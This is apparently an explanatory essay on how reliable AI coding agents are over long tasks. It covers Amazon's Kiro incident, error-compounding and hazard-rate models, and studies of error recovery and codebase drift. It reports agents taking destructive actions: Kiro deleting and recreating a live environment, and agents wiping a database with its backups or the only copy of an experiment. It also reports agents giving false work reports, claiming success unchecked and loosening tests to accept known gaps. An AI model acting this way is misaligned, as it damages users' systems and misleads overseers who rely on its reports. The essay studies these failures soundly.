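In mid-December, engineers at AWS, Amazon's cloud division, let the company's coding agent, Kiro, change a system that customers use. The agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment", causing a 13-hour interruption, according to a Financial Times report relayed in Channel Africa's *Amazon’s cloud hit by two outages involving AI tools in December*. Amazon blamed user error, in this case a misconfigured role, and argued that the same thing could happen with any developer tool or by hand. It said that the event affected only Cost Explorer, a service for tracking cloud spending, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customers inquired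 about it. It also said that the newspaper's claim of a second event affecting AWS was entirely false.

Employees had told the Financial Times, in *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, that AI tools had the same permissions as the person using them, and that the engineers had not needed the usual second person's approval. Amazon said that Kiro asks for authorization by default but that this engineer had broader permissions than expected. It has since made peer review mandatory for access to its live systems. Amazon is right that a person with the same access could do the same damage, but an agent can do it very quickly. Woodruff mentions another agent that, in April 2026, deleted a startup's live database and all its volume backups in nine seconds with a single command.

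*Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) describes four severe incidents in one week during the March outages on Amazon's retail site. In one of them, shoppers could not check out, see prices or open their accounts for about six hours. Amazon blamed that outage on "a software code deployment", according to *‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026). An internal document named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents, but someone deleted the reference before the meeting to discuss them. Dave Treadwell, the executive in charge, wrote that safeguards for generative AI were not yet fully established.

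Amazon responded that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and that none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon also says it has seen no compelling evidence that incidents are more common with AI tools, but The Register's *Amazon insists AI coding isn't source of outages* notes that Amazon has released no data that would let outsiders check.

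Accounts of the new approval rules also conflict. The Financial Times reported that junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes. Amazon denies this. The Indian broadcaster NDTV, drawing on a Business Insider report, describes a 90-day "code safety reset" for 335 systems that directly affect shoppers, during which engineers had to document each change and get two reviews before releasing it. Amazon's denial is compatible with the reset if the extra reviews applied to all changes, not only AI-assisted ones.

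We can infer little about error rates in generated code from the public evidence on these incidents. They are better evidence that the damage from a mistake depends on what an engineer or agent has permission to change. The reported reset also concentrated human review on the systems where failures do Amazon the most damage. Elsewhere, the company relies heavily on agents. In November 2026, it released AWS Emulator, which imitates its cloud services on a developer's computer. Goldberg (2026), in *How we built the agents that built AWS Emulator*, reports that thousands of autonomous agents wrote every line. A fault in the emulator could mislead a developer, but it would not by itself take down a live service.

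## How does the chance of failure grow with the length of a task?

The thousands of agents that wrote AWS Emulator had to make far more decisions than one agent does on a single change. The argument's second premise is that the chance that everything is right falls as more parts depend on one another. The simplest model of how fast it falls assumes that the error rate is fixed and errors are never repaired. Real agents may fail more or less often than they would under these assumptions, but most discussions of long tasks start from this model.

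### A fixed error rate

Suppose a task has *n* necessary steps, and an agent gets each one right with probability *p*, whatever happened before, and never repairs a mistake. The chance that the first two steps are both right is *p* × *p*, and the chance that all *n* are right is *p*ⁿ. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time would complete a 100-step task with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

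The chance of success drops to some level *s* after *n* = ln(*s*)/ln(*p*) steps, which is the solution to *p*ⁿ = *s*. For *p* = 0.99 and *s* = 0.5, *n* is about 69.

| Accuracy per step | Success over 100 steps | Length at 50% success | Length at 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | 69 steps | 1 step |
| 99.9% | 90% | 693 steps | 10 steps |
| 99.99% | 99% | 6,931 steps | 100 steps |

Errors compound, so an agent that looks almost perfect on a single step can fail most long tasks. But small gains in accuracy also make much longer tasks feasible. When the per-step accuracy *p* is close to 1, the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate doubles the length. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) points out that people usually cite the formula as bad news and overlook how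 much small gains help. Improving from 99% to 99.5% raises the length from 69 steps to 138, and improving again to 99.75% raises it to 276, though these shrinking gains would look like slowing progress on a test of short tasks.

The model doesn't describe coding agents exactly. If a typical problem in SWE-bench Verified took 100 necessary steps and agents repaired none of their mistakes, the strongest agents' 95% success rate would mean they made only about one mistake in 1,950 steps. More likely, agents fix some of their mistakes along the way, and many steps are not necessary, since opening the wrong file wastes a step without making the task fail.

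The steps may not be independent either. If two steps are each right 90% of the time, the chance that both are right is 81% when the errors are independent, 90% when they always occur together, and 80% when they never do. For such reasons, *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) treats *p*ⁿ as "only a baseline" and gives a more general formula. Each step has a hazard rate, which is the chance of failing at that step if all the earlier steps succeeded. The chance of completing the task is the product of one minus each hazard rate, so we need to know how the hazard rate changes during a task.

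### An experiment with a running total

To test whether accuracy stays constant, Sinha and colleagues gave models a simple job. Each model received a dictionary that matched common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. In each turn, it got one word, looked up the number and added it to a running total. The job takes no planning or outside knowledge, so failures come from mistakes in carrying out the steps.

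All but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. But even for the best of them, Qwen3-32B, the chance of an error-free run fell below 50% within 15 turns. At a constant 99% accuracy per turn, that drop would have taken 69 turns. The models' accuracy on individual turns also declined as the runs went on.

Accuracy might fall because the growing conversation makes each lookup harder, or because the models do worse after seeing their own mistakes. To separate these explanations, Sinha and colleagues varied the share of wrong answers in the earlier conversation and measured accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy was lower than at the start even when every earlier answer was right, so length alone did some harm. It dropped further as the share of wrong answers rose. The researchers call this second effect self-conditioning, and suggest that it happens because training teaches models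 to produce the most likely continuation of a text, even one full of errors. Length barely affected models with more than 200 billion parameters over 100 turns, but earlier errors still reduced their accuracy.

Versions of Qwen3 that reason in writing before answering did not have this problem. At turn 100, they were about as accurate when all their earlier answers were wrong as when all were right. The strongest coding agents now use models that reason in this way, so self-conditioning may be less of a concern for them than for the models in the main experiment. Self-conditioning also can't explain the first mistake in a run. Under the *p*ⁿ model that mistake is enough to make the task fail, so self-conditioning matters only where an agent could still have recovered.

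In a final test, the researchers measured how many additions each model could do in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If errors were independent, GPT-5 would make about one error in 9,800 additions and Gemini 2.5 Pro about one in 540. Their accuracy per addition would differ by less than 0.2 percentage points, but GPT-5 could complete a task 18 times as long.

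Keeping a running total is very different from software engineering, where steps vary in difficulty and a failed test can alert the agent to a mistake. The researchers also counted any mistake as final. Their experiment is good evidence that accuracy can fall during a run, but it doesn't measure how much a coding agent's accuracy falls.

### Constant and declining hazard rates

The steps in a real software task are hard to count, so METR measures a task's length by how long a skilled person takes to do it. METR (2026) uses about 230 tasks, which take people between one second and more than 20 hours, and each model usually attempts each task eight times. METR then fits an S-shaped curve relating the model's success rate to task length. The length at which the curve crosses 50% is the model's 50% time horizon.

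Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple explanation for the shape of these curves, which is that an agent may have the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, measured in human working time. This is the *p*ⁿ model with minutes in place of steps, so doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-hour task would have a 25% chance of completing a two-hour task. The agent's 50% horizon is then its half-life, by analogy with radioactive decay.

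With a constant hazard rate, the 80% horizon is ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or 32%, of the 50% horizon. The 90% horizon is about a seventh of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about a seventieth. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR estimated a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, a ratio of 25%, which Ord considered close enough to 32% given the noise in the data. Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks, that failing any one of them means failing the whole task, and that agents at the time were not very good at recovering from failures.

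People did not follow the same pattern. They succeeded on about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half. With a constant hazard rate, their success rate would have fallen to 6% at 12 hours, but it was still above 20%. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting earlier failures, or that the data might mix people of different ability.

In January 2026, Hamilton (2026) fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, a standard tool for studying survival times that allows the hazard rate to change. We can write it as

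success rate = 2^(−(t/T)^k)

where t is the length of the task, T is the 50% horizon and k sets the shape. When k is 1, the hazard rate is constant. When k is below 1, an agent becomes less likely to fail the further it gets, and when k is above 1 it becomes more likely to. Hamilton found that k was below 1 for every model, at 0.6 to 0.9 for the strongest ones, and about 0.37 for people. This persuaded Ord, who wrote in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* in February that agents "probably don't have a constant hazard rate" and that their k is typically about 0.6.

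To see how much the shape matters, take an agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours, a full working week.

| Success rate | Longest task if k = 1 | Longest task if k = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 35 minutes | 2 minutes |
| 90% | 6.1 hours | 1.7 hours |
| 80% | 12.9 hours | 6 hours |
| 50% | 40 hours | 40 hours |
| 20% | 93 hours | 163 hours |

For the same 50% horizon, an agent with a declining hazard rate (k = 0.6) succeeds more often on very long tasks than one with a constant hazard rate (k = 1), but it fails more often on short tasks. This helps someone who can tolerate many failures. Leaving an agent unsupervised requires a high success rate, so k = 0.6 is much worse than k = 1 for that purpose.

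### Why the 99% horizon is unknown

In a January note, METR (2026) points out that some tasks are worth automating only if the agent succeeds at least 98% of the time. The 50% horizon gives little indication of how long such tasks can be, because success curves that are similar near 50% can differ greatly at very high or low success rates.

Hamilton's Weibull curve and METR's curve fit the data about equally well, with each fitting better for seven of the 14 language models. But according to Ord, the 99% horizon is only a twentieth as long under the Weibull curve as under METR's. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull on general grounds but concludes that nobody knows which is right. The Weibull may also be unreliable at such high success rates. With the human value of k, 0.37, it implies that a person with a 50% horizon of 40 hours has a 99% horizon of about 1.5 seconds, which is hard to believe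 of a skilled professional.

Settling the matter would take far more tasks. By the same calculation as for the shutdown program, even a perfect score on 300 tasks would be barely enough to show, with 95% confidence, that the success rate is at least 99%. METR's January note says that estimating a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task lengths, and METR has fewer than that across its whole range. Hamilton estimates that distinguishing the two curves at failure rates around 0.01% would take more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks.

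The tasks would also have to be nearly free of mistakes. If 2% of them were impossible or had faulty grading, no model could score above 98%, and every model's 99% horizon would come out as zero.

METR's March note shows how much the estimates depend on the choice of curve. METR staff changed every failure by Claude Opus 4.6 on tasks under 15 minutes into a success. The resulting hypothetical model is strictly better than the real one, but its estimated 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled to more than 2 hours. METR's curve has only two adjustable numbers, so a few surprising failures on easy tasks flatten the whole curve. The task lengths are also uncertain. METR estimates that only 80% of individual human times are within about a factor of three of a task's true length.

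### Does the hazard rate really decline?

Even a perfectly measured curve could mislead, because tasks of the same length are not equally hard. Suppose that an agent has a constant hourly chance of failing, which is 10% in half of the tasks and 1% in the other half. Averaged over all the tasks, 5.5% of attempts fail in the first hour. By the 21st hour, most attempts at the harder tasks have failed, so most of the remaining attempts are at the easier ones, and only 2.2% of all remaining attempts fail in that hour. The hazard rate seems to fall by more than half, although it is constant within every task.

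Ord mentioned this possibility in a 2025 footnote. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that it applies to all the fitted curves with k below 1. Such a curve is compatible with a hazard rate that declines within each task, stays constant or even rises. Hamilton's result describes how success varies across METR's tasks, but it can't show that an agent's hazard rate falls during a task.

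Repeated attempts at the same task help show whether differences between tasks explain most of the failures. If they do, an agent's attempts at any one task should usually end the same way. Zhao cites an analysis by Nguyen and Fithian in which all of a model's attempts at a task had the same outcome in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the attempts were independent. A 50% success rate at a given task length therefore mostly reflects a mix of tasks that an agent nearly always completes and tasks that it nearly always fails, which fits the systematic errors described earlier.

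Zhao used these repeated attempts to estimate the hazard rate within tasks and found no evidence that it declines. The rate seemed to rise for nine of the ten leading models in the newer of METR's two data releases, but for none of the ten when Zhao kept only the tasks on which METR had timed people.

The method also assumes that the first hour of a ten-hour task is as hard as a one-hour task. Zhao tested a similar assumption with chains of simple arithmetic in which each result feeds into the next. Qwen3-8B got a 24-step chain right in 697 of 800 runs, but got the same 24 steps right in only 573 of 800 when the chain continued to 48. Most of the difference came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt, although they added only 144 tokens (the word fragments that models read). A second model, gpt-oss-20b, did 31.5 percentage points worse on the first 48 steps of a 96-step chain than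 on a 48-step chain. When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the second half of the chain as a new task, starting from the correct intermediate result, its error rate returned to that of the short task.

The experiment tested two small models on arithmetic chains, not agentic work, but it shows that the early steps of a task can be harder when the whole task is longer. METR's data could not show this because each of its tasks has only one length. The result also suggests that dividing long jobs into shorter ones could help, provided that a person or a program can confirm each intermediate result.

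### Separating compounding from harder steps

*Benchmarking the Residual* (Peng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three reasons an agent may fail on a long task. There may simply be more steps to get wrong, the individual steps may be harder than those in short tasks, or the agent's earlier work may make later steps harder. A falling success rate alone isn't enough to tell which cause is responsible.

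The researchers propose a way to test whether ordinary compounding explains why an agent fails at a long job, using an example with four repairs. Engineers first divide the job into stages that they can check separately. They start the agent at each stage from a clean, correct version of the earlier work and record how often it succeeds. If it completes each repair 80% of the time, ordinary compounding would give a success rate of 0.8⁴, or 41%, for the whole job. Then they have the same agent do the whole job without interruption. If it succeeds only 10% of the time, compounding can't account for the difference.

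Peng and colleagues define the "horizon residual" as the natural logarithm of the predicted success rate divided by the observed one. Here it is ln(0.41/0.10), or about 1.41. Zero means compounding explains the result, and a negative value means the agent did better than predicted. Engineers who also record success at each stage of the uninterrupted run can divide the residual among the stages to see where the shortfall appears, though its cause may lie in an earlier stage. To find the cause, they can repeat the run with one thing changed, for example by repairing the code between stages or clearing the agent's context.

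No study that Peng and colleagues reviewed had carried out the whole procedure, but some had done parts of it. In ChainSWE, a benchmark with 304 bugs in 100 sequences, agents fixed 58.9% of bugs when they started each time from correct code, and 36.5% when they had to build on their own earlier changes. The bugs were the same, so harder tasks don't explain the drop. Agents failed to fix 663 later bugs in sequence, but had fixed 318 of them when starting from correct code. In SWE-Milestone, agents scored about 80% or more on separate milestones, but at most 38% when they worked through the milestones continuously. These comparisons are strong evidence that an agent's own earlier work can make later steps harder. They don't measure the residual, though, because nobody has multiplied the separate scores into a prediction for a whole sequence.

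*APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) found that models completed long tasks more often than the product of their success rates on the separate subtasks would predict. It tested 19 models on sending requests to simulated web services, in single subtasks or in chains of up to 20. The models passed 93% of single subtasks and 74% of the 20-subtask chains. The chain rate was 33 percentage points higher than the product of the corresponding subtask rates. The 74% excludes chains that no model ever passed, and including them lowers it to 61%.

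This result is less encouraging for long tasks than it looks, because the formula assumes that every step is necessary, and many steps in these chains were not. The researchers designed later subtasks to depend on only some of the earlier ones, and half of the successful runs on the longest chains needed no more than 14 requests. The effective number of steps was therefore probably well below 20. The result is still a reason not to count every part of a project as a separate chance to fail.

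In *Beyond pass@1* (2026), Qwen3 30B declined faster than the formula predicts. It completed 75.8% of short tasks, which would imply 33% of tasks four times as long, but it completed only 22.2% of those. The paper attributes such gaps to agents that persist in an early mistake instead of recovering. Across all ten models in the study, however, the average success rate fell only from 76.3% to 50.5% over the same range, while the formula predicts a fall to about 34%. Either most of the models behaved differently from Qwen3 30B, or the longer tasks were not equivalent to four short ones in a row. The kind of work also matters. According to *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026), agents that act in physical or simulated spaces can break down after a few actions, while agents that use websites can remain reliable over a similar number.

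In *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of 1,547 papers, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) conclude that independent compounding is "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law". They found no general theory to replace it. Some of the evidence they cite doesn't look like a steady decline. In Vending-Bench, agents run a simulated vending machine business in runs that can exceed 20 million tokens. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model went badly off course in some runs and rarely recovered. These breakdowns weren't clearly connected to how full the model's context was, so a larger context would probably not prevent them.

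## Do coding agents notice and repair their own mistakes?

The *p*ⁿ model may be far too pessimistic because it treats every mistake as final, whereas an agent that sees a test fail can go back and fix the code. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the most detailed evidence on whether agents do this. It studies step-by-step records of 2,518 agent runs in which people had marked the mistakes, and releases 1,423 of the runs as a benchmark called TRAVERSE.

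### How people marked the mistakes

Most of the runs (1,851) were attempts at Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks such as configuring a system or processing data. Rahman and colleagues call these tasks "computer use", but the agents worked entirely at a command line. Another 565 runs were attempts to resolve issues from SWE-bench and similar collections, and 102 were analyses of biological data. In the software and command-line runs, the agents used five models from 2025 (Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2, Qwen3-Coder and Kimi K2) in four harnesses.

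A step counted as a mistake if the agent committed to a decision that changed something, rather than just reading a file, and that decision was wrong given what the agent knew at the time and led the run away from a solution. The step still counted if a later one could undo the harm.

Most of the step labels came from earlier collections, which Rahman's team checked and standardized. Li, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *CodeTracer*, had produced many of them by tracing failed tests back to the earliest decision that caused the failure. Two annotators then independently looked for the first mistake in every run, and they sometimes disagreed. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.77 on whether a run contained a mistake and 0.73 on which step contained the first one.

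### Recovery in software and command-line tasks

Rahman and colleagues count an agent as having recovered if it made a mistake and still solved the task. Agents recovered far more often on software issues than on command-line tasks.

| | Software issues | Command-line tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with at least one mistake | 259 of 565 | 829 of 1,851 |
| Solved despite a mistake | 72% | 19% |
| Chance of a wrong step after a correct one | 3.0% | 5.3% |
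| Chance of a wrong step after a wrong one | 40.4% | 58.1% |

Across the whole study, agents recovered in only 30.5% of the runs that contained a mistake. This figure is low because 829 of those 1,122 runs were command-line tasks, where agents recovered only 19% of the time. They recovered in 72% of the 259 software runs. The software figure is more relevant to an agent fixing bugs in an established project, but it is somewhat uncertain because the paper gives it as 72% in the text and 76% in a chart.

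Wrong steps clearly cluster. Rahman and colleagues conclude that one error makes the next 11 to 14 times more likely, but task difficulty could explain some of the clustering. Agents make more mistakes on hard tasks, so a wrong step is a sign that the task is hard and that the next step would probably have been risky anyway.

### A worked example

We can use the software figures to see how much recovery matters. Suppose that the chance of a wrong step depends only on whether the previous step was right. After a correct step the agent goes wrong 3.0% of the time, and after a wrong step it gets the next one right 59.6% of the time. If *w* is the share of wrong steps in the long run, then moves from right to wrong must balance moves from wrong to right:

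0.030 × (1 − *w*) = 0.596 × *w*

This gives *w* = 0.030/0.626, or about 4.8%. The annotators marked 737 of the 17,117 software steps (4.3%) as wrong, so this simple model fits the overall share well.

A software run had 28 steps on average. If the agent starts from a correct state and has a 97% chance of getting each step right, the chance that it makes no mistake is 0.97²⁸, or 43%. If every mistake were fatal, that would also be its success rate. But if it recovers in 72% of the runs with mistakes, the success rate rises to 43% + 0.72 × 57%, or about 84%.

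This calculation assumes that the risk of a first mistake is the same at every step, that recovery is equally likely whatever the mistake, and that every run without a mistake succeeds. The last assumption is too optimistic. In about half of the failed software runs, the annotators found no single first mistake, often because the run went wrong gradually. The study's counts imply that about a quarter of the software runs without a marked mistake failed, and that agents solved roughly 74% of the tasks rather than 84%. Recovery still accounts for a large part of that 74%, since nearly half of the solved software runs contained a mistake.

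The assumption of constant risk fits command-line tasks less well. If each step had a 5.3% chance of a mistake, only about 17% of 33-step runs would be free of mistakes, but the annotators found no mistakes in 55% of the runs. Some of the gap arises because the runs varied in length. The rest suggests that mistakes are concentrated in particular tasks, as the repeated attempts in METR's data also indicated.

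### Noticing a mistake and fixing it

Rahman and colleagues had language models read what each agent wrote after its first mistake to judge whether the agent had noticed it. On software issues, the agents overlooked the mistake in 76% of cases. The researchers attribute these agents' high recovery rate to the feedback they get. A failing test or an error message shows that something is wrong, and the agent can fix it without realizing that an earlier decision caused it. On command-line tasks, agents usually noticed the mistake but still could not produce a working solution.

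Noticing a mistake made little difference to whether agents recovered, in either kind of task. Software agents recovered 76% of the time whether or not they had noticed the mistake. Command-line agents recovered 18% of the time when they had noticed and 16% when they had not. When nothing was visibly broken, agents caught their first mistake in only about one run in seven.

Rahman and colleagues describe their results on noticing and recovery as "directional" because the samples are smaller than for their other findings. Some of the software runs also came from OpenHands, a harness that does not show the agent's reasoning, so the judges may have missed cases where an agent noticed its mistake. The two groups of tasks differed in more than feedback. By the study's counts, agents solved only about 37% of the command-line tasks, so mistakes in those tasks may have been harder to recover from.

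Comparing different errors within the same kind of work shows the effect of feedback more clearly. *LH-Bench* (2026) reports on 96 runs in which agents turned visual designs into working web pages, making 590 errors and correcting 70% of them. The agents corrected more than 85% of errors when the feedback resembled a compiler's, naming a fault in the syntax or the build, but 17% when the only sign was an ambiguous configuration problem. Configuration problems may be harder to fix even with a clear message, but the size of the gap suggests that clear feedback also helps.

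*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes 2023 tests on reasoning problems in which models that reconsidered their answers without outside help often got no better and sometimes got worse, but reliable feedback helped them. It adds that a failing test can reveal a symptom without revealing its cause.

Agents can spend many steps fixing the wrong problem. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 1,794 Terminal-Bench runs by seven models in three harnesses, 610 of them successful. In 24% of the failed runs, the agent detected an error but mostly repaired the wrong problem. These runs accounted for 39% of all the steps agents took after the point from which they never recovered. Visible signs of error were about equally common in successful runs (74%) and failed ones (72%). When these signs appeared, agents responded to at least one in 92% of the successful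 runs but only 37% of the failed ones.

Giving an agent more steps does not solve this. Li and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 solved 38% of tasks within 40 steps, just under 42% within 100, and no more after that. GPT-5 made no gains after 40 steps. Agents that had settled on a wrong explanation tended to use the extra steps to pursue it.

### Mistakes that stay hidden

Software feedback helps an agent catch a mistake only when the mistake produces feedback. Zhao and colleagues describe an agent that had to build a website inside a code repository. At step 2, its command to enter the repository failed without printing anything. The agent assumed the command had worked and wrote every page in the wrong folder. It got its first error message at step 23, when it tried to save the finished work and learned that it was not in a repository.

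Gaps like this are typical, though this one was longer than usual. In half of the failed runs, the agent had made the decisive error by step 7, but the first visible sign typically came around step 16. In 58% of failures, the agent already had the information it needed but ignored, forgot or misread it, or acted without checking an assumption, rather than lacking the necessary skill.

Zhao's team gives a more favorable picture of recovery than Rahman's, although about 71% of its runs came from Li and colleagues' collection, which Rahman's team also used. Zhao's team found that 71% of successful runs had recovered from at least one error, whereas only 23% of the solved command-line runs in Rahman's data contained a mistake. Zhao's team counted any problematic step as an error, including small slips, while Rahman's counted only decisions that led away from a solution. Agents evidently fix many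 small slips, so a recovery rate means little unless the study defines what counts as an error.

Failed runs can also end with a step that looks correct. Rahman and colleagues call this a silent failure, and such failures made up 84.1% of the failed software and command-line runs. The figure is high partly because of the definition, since 43% of all failed runs had no marked first mistake and so could not end on a step counted as wrong. Still, someone who read only the end of a failed software or command-line run would usually see nothing wrong.

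An agent can complete its task and still cause serious damage along the way. In one run, an agent ran out of disk space and deleted the largest folder it found, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment. The agent completed its task, so the benchmark scored the run as a success. In a sample of 2,518 runs, Rahman and colleagues found between 3 and 14 solved runs with an irreversible, destructive action of this kind, depending on which language model did the judging. Such runs are rare, but a recovery rate based on final outcomes would not reveal them.

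*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* suggests that agents often fail to use evidence of their own mistakes. In the study, Claude annotated 95 failed runs by multi-agent systems, most of which were answering questions rather than writing code. In 68 of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run ended, but the agents acted on it in only 7. Agents often noticed that they were repeating themselves and changed their next action, but kept the belief that had caused the repetition. No response fully removed the error.

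That last result is less striking than it sounds, because the study included only failed runs and traced each failure to a fault whose effects lasted until the end. If an agent had fully repaired the fault, the run would probably have succeeded and been left out of the sample. People also did not independently check Claude's annotations, although in 59% of the 88 runs with an earlier human label, Claude placed the start of the trouble within one step of that label. The unused evidence is more informative because it suggests that a separate check could have caught many of the errors.

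### What newer models change

The coding models in these studies date from 2025, and newer ones may recover more often. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) compared models on the same graphical desktop tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, repaired 43.8% of its errors, while Claude Sonnet 4.5, released later that year, repaired 64.4%. But repairing only some errors did not help much. Across all the study's desktop and web tasks, agents completed 60% of the runs in which they repaired every error, 18% of those in which they repaired only some, and about 21% of those in which they repaired none.

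*FeatureArc* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten newer agents, including ones built on Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Each agent built a software feature in two to ten stages, continuing from its own code. Hidden tests graded every stage, but the agents never saw the results. In 94.9% of the stages that followed a failed one, the agent did not notice the earlier error. Claude Opus 5.5, the strongest of the ten, missed it in 95.2%. The agents noticed the error in 50 stages and repaired it in 34 of them.

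Agents could run their own tests before finishing a stage, so the count excluded mistakes they had already caught. The result therefore does not mean that agents overlook 95% of all their mistakes. The counted errors had survived the agent's own checks, and such errors matter most if no person will review the code.

The agents' own tests were a poor guide to whether their code worked. When an agent's last test passed, the new behavior passed the hidden tests 52.7% of the time, hardly more than the 50.4% for all stages. Wang and colleagues point out that a test can cover the right requirement and still expect the wrong result, so an agent that misreads a specification can write the same misreading into both the code and the test. Agents also tended to dismiss failing tests without checking the cause. In 321 of the 367 stages that ended with a failing test, the agent attributed the failure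 to something unrelated or to an older fault, but it had run the test on the original code to check in only 23 of these.

An engineer who delegates work often relies on the agent's closing report, which can also be wrong. In *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026), agents worked through chains of large requests, each with a time limit of several hours. When agents failed, they often stopped early and reported success after checking the work only against their own expectations of what it should do.

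In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) checked 435 work reports from real sessions between developers and agents against the record of what the agent had done. They found a false or unsupported claim in 37% of the reports. In one session, an agent added code to create some missing database tables and told the user that the tables would now exist. The user restarted the server and got the same errors. The new code called a routine that discarded every instruction it received, because each one began with a comment. The agent discovered this only after the user complained.

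A false claim does not always mean the code is faulty, because an agent can finish a job and misreport how it tested the result. But when users challenged a claim, resolving it took them 4.3 more messages on average, and almost 13 minutes of the agent's time.

### Finding the mistake with another model

A second model might catch hidden mistakes that an agent misses in its own work. Rahman and colleagues gave the TRAVERSE runs to six leading models and asked each to identify the first mistake. On software issues, the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, identified the right step in 26.8% of the faulty runs, and Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 7.2%. On command-line tasks, the best score was 32.3%, by GPT-5.5. The models did better when they only had to come close, and GPT-5.5 got within three steps of the first mistake in almost half of the software runs.

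The models were also unreliable at telling whether a software run contained a mistake. GPT-5.5 flagged 82% of the faulty runs, but about two in five of the runs it flagged had no mistake. Claude Opus 4.6 missed about two thirds of the faulty runs. These scores do not measure how well AI code review works, because locating a wrong step in a long record is a different task from reviewing a finished change, and all six models are older than the strongest ones that Wang and colleagues tested.

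Rahman's team then trained Scout, a small verifier with 4 billion parameters, on 1,904 of the labeled runs. Most steps in a run are correct, so a verifier can look accurate by approving everything. To prevent this, the team multiplied Scout's score on the correct steps by its score on the wrong ones, so approving every step of a faulty run scored zero. They report that Scout locates the first mistake in a run more accurately than the much larger models.

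The researchers also used Scout to choose among several attempts at the same task, keeping the one it estimated was most likely to be correct. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, this raised the success rate from 81.8% for a single attempt to 90.2%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 84.3% when choosing from the same attempts. On SWE-bench Verified, the gain was smaller, from 75.6% to 78.0%. This method requires the agent to do the task several times, and Scout can't help if every attempt contains the same error.

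Stopping a bad run early would save more, but it is harder. Zhao and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the first part of a run and judge whether the agent was already past the point of recovery. 82% of its alarms were correct, but even when given the task's requirements, it detected only 28.8% of the runs that had passed that point. It gave almost no warning before runs reached it.

Checking an agent's report seems easier. Yang and colleagues built a detector with GPT-6 Astra that compares each claim in a report with the record of the work. It scored 93% on a measure that balances missed false claims against false alarms, about 13 points higher than the same model when simply asked to find unfaithful claims. The detector can catch an agent claiming that a test passed when it never ran the test. But if the agent ran a test that expected the wrong result and truthfully reported that it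 passed, the record would support the report and the error would remain.

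## What happens to a codebase that agents keep extending?

An error that survives one task becomes part of the code the next agent starts from. Over many changes, these errors could make a codebase steadily harder to extend, even if each agent does fairly well on its own task.

### How one flaw spreads

Suppose the photo site keeps its first like button, which loses a like when two visitors press it at the same time. Its only test uses one visitor, so the test passes. A month later, someone asks for likes on comments. A new agent, with no memory of the first, copies the photo code and its weak test. The third request is for a way to take back a like, and the agent implements it differently in the two copies, so a photo's count stops at zero but a comment's can go negative.

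Next, the firm wants a weekly list of popular photos. The agent building it notices that the counts don't match the log of button presses, assumes that a small gap is normal, and writes a test that allows it. When a user finally complains about lost likes on a photo, a fifth agent fixes the photo code, but comments still lose likes. Because the test allows a small gap, it could also miss the next fault of this kind.

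Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, describe a real case in which an agent had to make an old program work under Python 3, which lacks some names the program used. The original developers had defined the missing names once for the whole file, but the agent edited only the lines its task touched. Its version passed the tests for that task and the next one. But code added later relied on the missing names, so 8 of 10 tests failed after the third task, for a reason unrelated to that task.

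### Does a 5% drift compound?

For example, if each unreviewed change left the code 5% off what its owners wanted, and each deviation compounded the earlier ones, the codebase would be 28% off after five changes (1.05⁵ − 1) and almost 63% off after ten (1.05¹⁰ − 1).

This assumes that all the deviations go in the same direction. If they are independent and equally likely to go in either direction, their typical total grows only with the square root of their number, so ten changes of 5% give about 16% (5% × √10). Repair also lowers the total. If each change adds 5 percentage points in the same direction but removes a fifth of the existing drift, the drift never exceeds 25%, because at that level each change removes as much as it adds.

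Real deviations probably go in the same direction to some extent, since agents make systematic errors and copy flawed code they find in a project. But the illustration doesn't define what it means for code to be 5% off, so nobody can check the figure directly. Researchers have instead counted things like failing tests, duplicated lines and complicated functions.

### Agents that extend their own programs

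*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 36 programming problems with 196 stages in total. In one problem, the agent writes a tool that searches Python files, then extends it to other languages, more complex patterns and automatic fixes. At each stage, the agent starts from its own earlier code, without the earlier conversation, and it never sees the tests.

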